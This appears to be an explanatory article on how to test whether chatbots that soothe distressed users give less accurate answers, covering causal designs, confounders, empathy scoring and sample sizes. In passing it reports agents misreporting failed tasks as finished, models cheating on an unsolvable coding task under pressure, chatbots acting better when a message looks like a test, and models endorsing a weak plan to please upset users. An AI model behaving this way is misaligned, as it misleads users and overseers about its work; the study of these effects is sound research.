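The total effect is the accuracy lost when users of the ordinary product write in distress, which is 6 points here. Soothing lowers accuracy by 2 points when the message is calm and by 7 when it is distressed, so the interaction is 5 points. When the chatbot is instructed not to calm the user, distressed wording lowers accuracy by only 1 point (from 90% to 89%), so the direct path from emotional words to a wrong answer explains little of the total effect. If distressed wording had still lowered accuracy by 6 points under that instruction, soothing would not explain the loss.

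Soothing may not cause exactly 5 of the 6 points. When the user is upset, a chatbot that is free to choose its response may also shorten its answer or suggest a break, and an instruction not to soothe might stop it from doing those things too.

### Did the chatbot's reading of the mood cause the loss?

The six cells vary the message and the strategy, but they do not directly control which emotion the chatbot infers. At a minimum, researchers need to check that the chatbot detected the distress, for example by having a separate copy of the model label the emotion in each message.

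A positive check still doesn't prove that the inferred emotion mattered. A larger loss on the messages that the copy labelled distressed doesn't prove it either, because those messages may contain stronger and more distracting words.

If a separate detector passes a mood label to the answering model, a tester with access to the system can go further by sending the same message with the label "distressed" or "calm" attached at random. If the "distressed" label lowered accuracy when the chatbot was free to choose whether to calm the user, but not when it was forbidden to, that would be good evidence that reading the user as distressed leads the chatbot to soothe them, and that soothing makes its answers worse. In a model without a separate detector, the nearest equivalent is to remove the direction that represents the user's emotion from the model's internal activity.

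### Replies that happened to be soothing

Comparing the accuracy of soothing and other replies in ordinary conversations would take less work than an experiment, but it wouldn't show whether soothing causes errors. People are more upset when a problem is hard, so the chatbot is likely to soothe them more often on hard problems, which get more wrong answers however it talks.

In this invented example, soothing has no effect at all. The chatbot gets 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right, whether or not it soothes the user:

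| | Soothing replies | Other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 100 | 400 |
| Hard questions | 300 | 200 |
| Right answers | 72.5% | 85.0% |

The soothing replies look 12.5 points worse only because three-quarters of them answer hard questions.

Asking the same question many times removes the bias from differences in difficulty, but some bias remains. When the model fails to find a bug, for example, it may comfort the user because it has little else to offer, in which case the failure caused the soothing rather than the reverse.

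Companies face the same problem when they test tools that staff can ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which randomly chosen customer-service agents were given an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and suggested messages. The agents decided when to use it, so comparing chats in which they used it with chats in which they didn't would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared all the agents who had access with all those who did not, then estimated the effect of using the assistant.

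The same method works for soothing. First compare accuracy by instruction, whatever the chatbot did with it. Then divide by how much the instruction changed its behavior:

effect of soothing = difference in accuracy / difference in the share of soothing replies

In the first table, accuracy on distressed messages differs by 7 points between the two instructions. If 95% of replies were soothing under one and 15% under the other, the estimated effect is −7 / 0.80, or about −8.8 points among the replies that the instruction made soothing.

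This calculation assumes that the instruction affects accuracy only through soothing, which can easily be false. For example, the warmth prompt that Shi and colleagues borrowed raised Llama's math score by 26 points, apparently because a long prompt helped it organize its reasoning. Testers should therefore write several versions of each instruction and check that they give similar results.

### Rivals to emotion

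A distressed message usually differs from a calm one in other ways, any of which could change the answer.

| Rival | How it can look like an effect of emotion | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Sad messages are often about illness or death | Keep the question the same, and add calm messages on sad topics |
| Urgency | "I need this now" asks for a quick answer | State the same deadline calmly |
| Stakes | A possible job loss can make a model cautious | State the same stakes calmly |
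| Stated beliefs | Upset users may say what they think is wrong | Include the same belief in both versions, or in neither |
| Length | Upset people may write more, over more messages | Add unemotional text and match the number of messages |
| Remembered facts | The chatbot may know about a divorce or an illness | Turn memory off, or use the same profile for both versions |

Urgency and stakes are especially hard to separate from despair. In one of the "desperate" sentences in EMOFACT, the test by Shi and colleagues, the user will lose a scholarship unless they get the right answer within the hour. This combines a deadline and a threat with an emotion, and any of the three could cause the loss of accuracy on medical questions after desperate sentences.

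*Under Pressure* (2026) tests small language models on a coding task that they can't complete honestly, then sends them one of eight follow-up messages, in tones such as calm, urgency, approval and shame. But the messages differ in their instructions as well as their tone. The calm one asks for the "most truthful" answer, while the pressuring one says that "a narrow shortcut is acceptable", so a model that cheats more under pressure may just be following instructions.

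### Controlling for length

*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) has one of the best published controls for conversation length. In its scripts, a user has decided on weak evidence to quit a job. One user wants to write full-time but has about 500 followers, earns $75 a month from essays and has six months' savings. The user gives these facts in a single message, over several unemotional messages, or over the same number of distressed ones, then asks whether quitting is a good choice.

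Six commercial models each had 54 of these conversations, 324 in all. A judge model that couldn't see the condition scored how strongly each reply endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100:

| How the user gives the facts | Endorsement |
|---|---|
| One message | 12.2 |
| Several unemotional messages | 18.6 |
| Several distressed messages | 31.5 |

Comparing only the first and last rows would have attributed all 19.3 points to emotion. With the middle row included, emotion accounts for 12.9 points. The other 6.4 points, from spreading the facts over several messages, were not statistically significant, but the experiment can't rule out a real effect of length.

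Five of the six models endorsed the plan significantly more when the user was distressed. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose score fell slightly, from 10.1 to 6.9. Scores from a second judge model, made by a different company, showed nearly the same average effect (13.9 points).

The distressed user also says things like "I can only breathe when I write". That is a reason to change careers as well as an expression of feeling, so some extra support for the plan may be reasonable. A bigger problem is that four of the eight items in the endorsement score are encouragement, optimism, praise and a supportive tone. A reply that gave the same warnings in kinder words would score higher, so the 12.9 points mix comfort with a change in the advice.

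Checking the raw replies also changed the conclusions. At first, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 seemed unaffected by emotion. Shin and colleagues then found that Gemini had used up its word allowance on reasoning and sent fragments with a median length of 46 characters, while GPT-5.5 had sent empty replies. After they fixed the settings and reran those conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest effect of all, 22.6 points.

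### Remembered facts

A chatbot with memory may respond to what it knows about a user as well as to the user's mood. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave fifteen models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile. The test includes questions such as what a man named Kevin is most likely to feel after an unexpected promotion. Kevin isn't the user, so the user's background shouldn't affect the answer.

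The researchers showed people pairs of user profiles and asked whether two such users, both trying to be correct, would answer a question differently. They dropped the 9 of 42 questions for which at least 20% of the judgments were yes.

Each of 30 profiles had an advantaged version, with wealth and good connections, and a disadvantaged one. These are the scores for five of the models:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
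|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Fang and colleagues report that adding a user profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always lowering them. They also report that the flip rate, the share of answers that changed when they added a profile, was higher for disadvantaged users.

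Comparing answers with and without a user profile does not isolate the effect of the profile's content, because the profile also adds text. Testing a distressed message without a control sentence has the same flaw. Another experiment by the same researchers suggests how much added text can matter. Putting an unrelated conversation before each question lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 69% to 44%, whereas a user profile had lowered it by less than 2 points. GPT-OSS's score fell from 64% to 44% after an unrelated conversation, although profiles had improved it.

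Comparing advantaged with disadvantaged users is fairer, since both have profiles, and the researchers found no sign that the profiles' length or sentiment explained the gap. That gap is 5 points for DeepSeek-R1 and under 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each of the 33 questions is worth about 3 points, so the gaps amount to about one or two questions on average. All the models are now old. The lesson for testing a chatbot is that it must remember the same history for a distressed user and a calm one, or no history for either.

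### Scoring the replies

A grader who reads "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this" knows which version of the message the chatbot received, and may grade a kind reply more leniently. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, users rated the emotion-sensitive chatbot more knowledgeable than the other chatbot, although it did not improve their mood significantly more.

To avoid this, one person removes the purely comforting sentences, much as in Ariel and Laban's deletion test. A second person grades what is left against the reference answer, without seeing the user's emotional sentence or the instruction to the chatbot. The first person has to keep comforting sentences that also make a factual claim, such as "Don't worry, that rash is harmless," because the claim might be wrong.

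Other graders score empathy on the complete replies. If a single score covered both empathy and accuracy, kindness could offset wrong answers. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. It found that some users were dissatisfied with tasks the agent had completed, while some failed tasks seemed finished because the agent misreported the result.

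Length can distort empathy scores as well. The pilot for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of chatbots that coach people to exercise, had only a few participants, and they found the version without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying. The empathetic version wrote longer replies and expressed empathy in every one, so participants may have disliked the length or the repetition more than the empathy.

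### Can software score empathy?

Having people rate thousands of replies is too slow and expensive, so most researchers use software. Shi and colleagues tested how closely software ratings match people's. For each question, one model wrote an empathetic reply and an unempathetic one with similar content and length, and another model wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply from 1 to 5. Their scores varied a lot, but they mostly agreed on which of two replies was more empathetic, so the researchers tested whether each software scorer picked the same reply as the people did.

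| Scorer | Everyday questions | Questions with a right answer | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocioT Warmth, an earlier measure | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Best small model trained for the task | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Guessing between two replies would score about 0.5, so the earlier measure usually rated the wrong one higher. This is likely because it favors short text. It gave "Just OK." 0.187 and a three-part expression of sympathy 0.091, and many of the test pairs set an empathetic reply against a short neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues had used this measure to track warmth training, but human raters also found their trained models warmer, so the finding that training increased warmth doesn't depend on the measure.

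Even the best judge model disagreed with people on one pair in five, and the judge models were less reliable when the difference in empathy was subtle. They are accurate enough to show that replies in one condition are warmer on average, but not to classify individual replies as soothing or not.

### How many questions?

The right number depends on how often answers change and on the smallest loss that the tester wants to detect. Suppose that distressed wording turns 4% of right answers wrong and 2% of wrong answers right, as shares of all the questions. Then 6% of the pairs change outcome and accuracy falls by 2 points. The number of pairs needed is approximately

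*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

where *d* is the share of pairs that change and *δ* is the fall in accuracy. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect (5% significance). For this example:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.06 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,170 pairs

Without pairs, the tester would send calm messages about one set of questions and distressed messages about another. If the chatbot gets 95% and 93% right, each set needs

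*n* = 7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.0004 ≈ 2,210 questions

The test takes 4,420 replies without pairing and 2,340 with it. Pairing helps because most questions are easy or hard in both versions, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect the comparison.

Smaller effects take many more pairs to detect. To detect a 1-point fall when the same 6% of pairs change, the tester needs about 4,700 pairs. The number also rises when more answers change in both directions. Li and colleagues found that 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong after an anxious sentence, while accuracy fell by 1.2 points. They used 949 questions, but would have needed about 7,400 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

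Testing for an interaction takes even more data, because it compares two differences. If 6% of pairs change under each instruction and the changes are unrelated, the tester needs about 2,350 questions, each in four versions, to find out whether soothing lowers accuracy by 2 points more when the user is distressed. This comes to about 9,400 replies.

Asking ten different questions shows how a chatbot behaves in general better than asking one question ten times. Repeating a question measures more precisely how the chatbot handles it, but that question may be unusual. The emotional sentences need to vary too. If 1,170 questions all begin with "I feel like crying", the experiment measures the effect of that sentence, not of distress in general.

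### What a live product adds

Researchers who use a model through a programming interface can usually choose the version and write the system prompt. The consumer app may add hidden instructions, a memory, and a router that chooses which model answers each message. If the app sends distressed messages to a different model, tests of the usual model through the interface will miss the effect of that switch. Testers of the app should record the model label on each reply. They should still include replies from the other model when measuring the total effect of emotion, because real users receive them and the switch is one of the ways emotion changes the answer.

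Companies update their models without notice, so the tester should send the two versions of each question within minutes of each other, in random order. Repeating a few fixed questions throughout the test helps reveal an update. A result applies only to the model version that produced it, so Luo and colleagues recommend retesting robustness with each new model.

A chatbot can give different answers to identical messages. To measure this, the tester sends each calm message twice and counts how many answers switch between right and wrong. If 5% switch when the wording stays the same and 6% switch when the message is reworded to sound distressed, most of the switches after rewording are probably due to chance.

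A chatbot with memory can carry its reading of a user's mood from one conversation to the next. After 50 messages from a desperate student, it may treat a calm 51st message as coming from the same desperate person. Testers can reduce this problem by using a separate new account for each condition or by switching memory off, though switching it off leaves out a feature that many users have on.

In long conversations, the tester has to decide what the user says next. A fixed script keeps the conditions equal, but the scripted user may ignore a question the chatbot has just asked. A simulated user can answer it, but the conversations being compared may then differ for reasons unrelated to emotion. It makes sense to try both methods and see whether their results agree.

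The chatbot may also behave unusually well when a message looks like a test. Many test messages look artificial, such as an exam question followed by a sentence about drowning in despair. If the distressed versions look more artificial than the calm ones, that could also explain a difference in the answers that seems to come from emotion. Writing new questions in ordinary users' words reduces this risk. Researchers can also ask a separate copy of the model how likely each message is to be a test, and check whether the distressed and calm versions get similar ratings.

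### Outside tests, company logs and company trials

| | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test | Whether emotional wording changes a product's answers to test questions | Which hidden step caused the change, and how often it affects real users |
| Company logs | How common upset users are, and what tends to happen in their conversations | Whether emotion caused a bad answer or followed it |
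| Randomized company trial | Whether changing the detector or the strategy changes results for real users | Whether answers were right, unless someone checks them |

Narayan and colleagues' study of patients with aneurysms is a published outside test that measures both emotion and answer quality. The researchers could see that Claude gave a definite answer less often when patients were afraid of treatment, but they couldn't see whether it had classified those patients as afraid.

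*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of company logs. It covers 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. A model labelled the stakes, the user's politeness and any friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, but nobody checked whether the answers were correct. About half of the conversations contained friction. The researchers received only totals for groups of similar conversations, which protects users' privacy but prevents anyone from following a conversation from an angry message to the next answer.

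These logs can also mislead. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns and trivial ones 6.5, so any comparison by stakes is partly a comparison by length. One group of users also reacted to refusals by adding urgency and emotional appeals, so anyone relying on a simple correlation would mistake the emotional wording for the cause of the refusals.

The labels are uncertain. Shao and colleagues compared the model's labels with their own on ten sample conversations for each measure, and the labels initially matched 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until agreement on the samples reached 100%. Because they fitted the instructions to those conversations, the 100% doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new ones.

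Randomized trials at companies are the best way to learn about cause and effect in real use, but none of the published ones randomizes soothing. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomized experiments at a loan-collection firm on how AI agents that do emotional labor (showing the feelings a job requires) affect economic performance. It compares AI agents with human employees, and the two groups differ in much more than the emotions they display.

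At Alibaba, the AI assistant raised customers' ratings and lowered their dissatisfaction, but had no significant effect on how many came back with the same issue within three days. A company that looked only at ratings would have concluded that it was solving more problems. Although average ratings rose, the agents whom customers had rated highest before the trial received lower ratings with the assistant, and more of their customers came back. The trial measured both satisfaction and resolution, but not how upset customers were at the start.

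Nobody appears to have published a trial that randomizes how a chatbot uses its reading of a user's mood and then checks its answers. A company with a detector could run one fairly easily. The chatbot would respond to the flag as usual for a random half of the flagged messages and ignore it for the rest. Experts who didn't know which answers came from which half would then grade a sample, or a program would run the code. Messages that suggest a risk of suicide or violence would have to be excluded, because withholding help from those users to improve an estimate would be indefensible. The result would therefore apply to users such as a programmer in tears, but not to the users at risk, for whom companies say they built these detectors.
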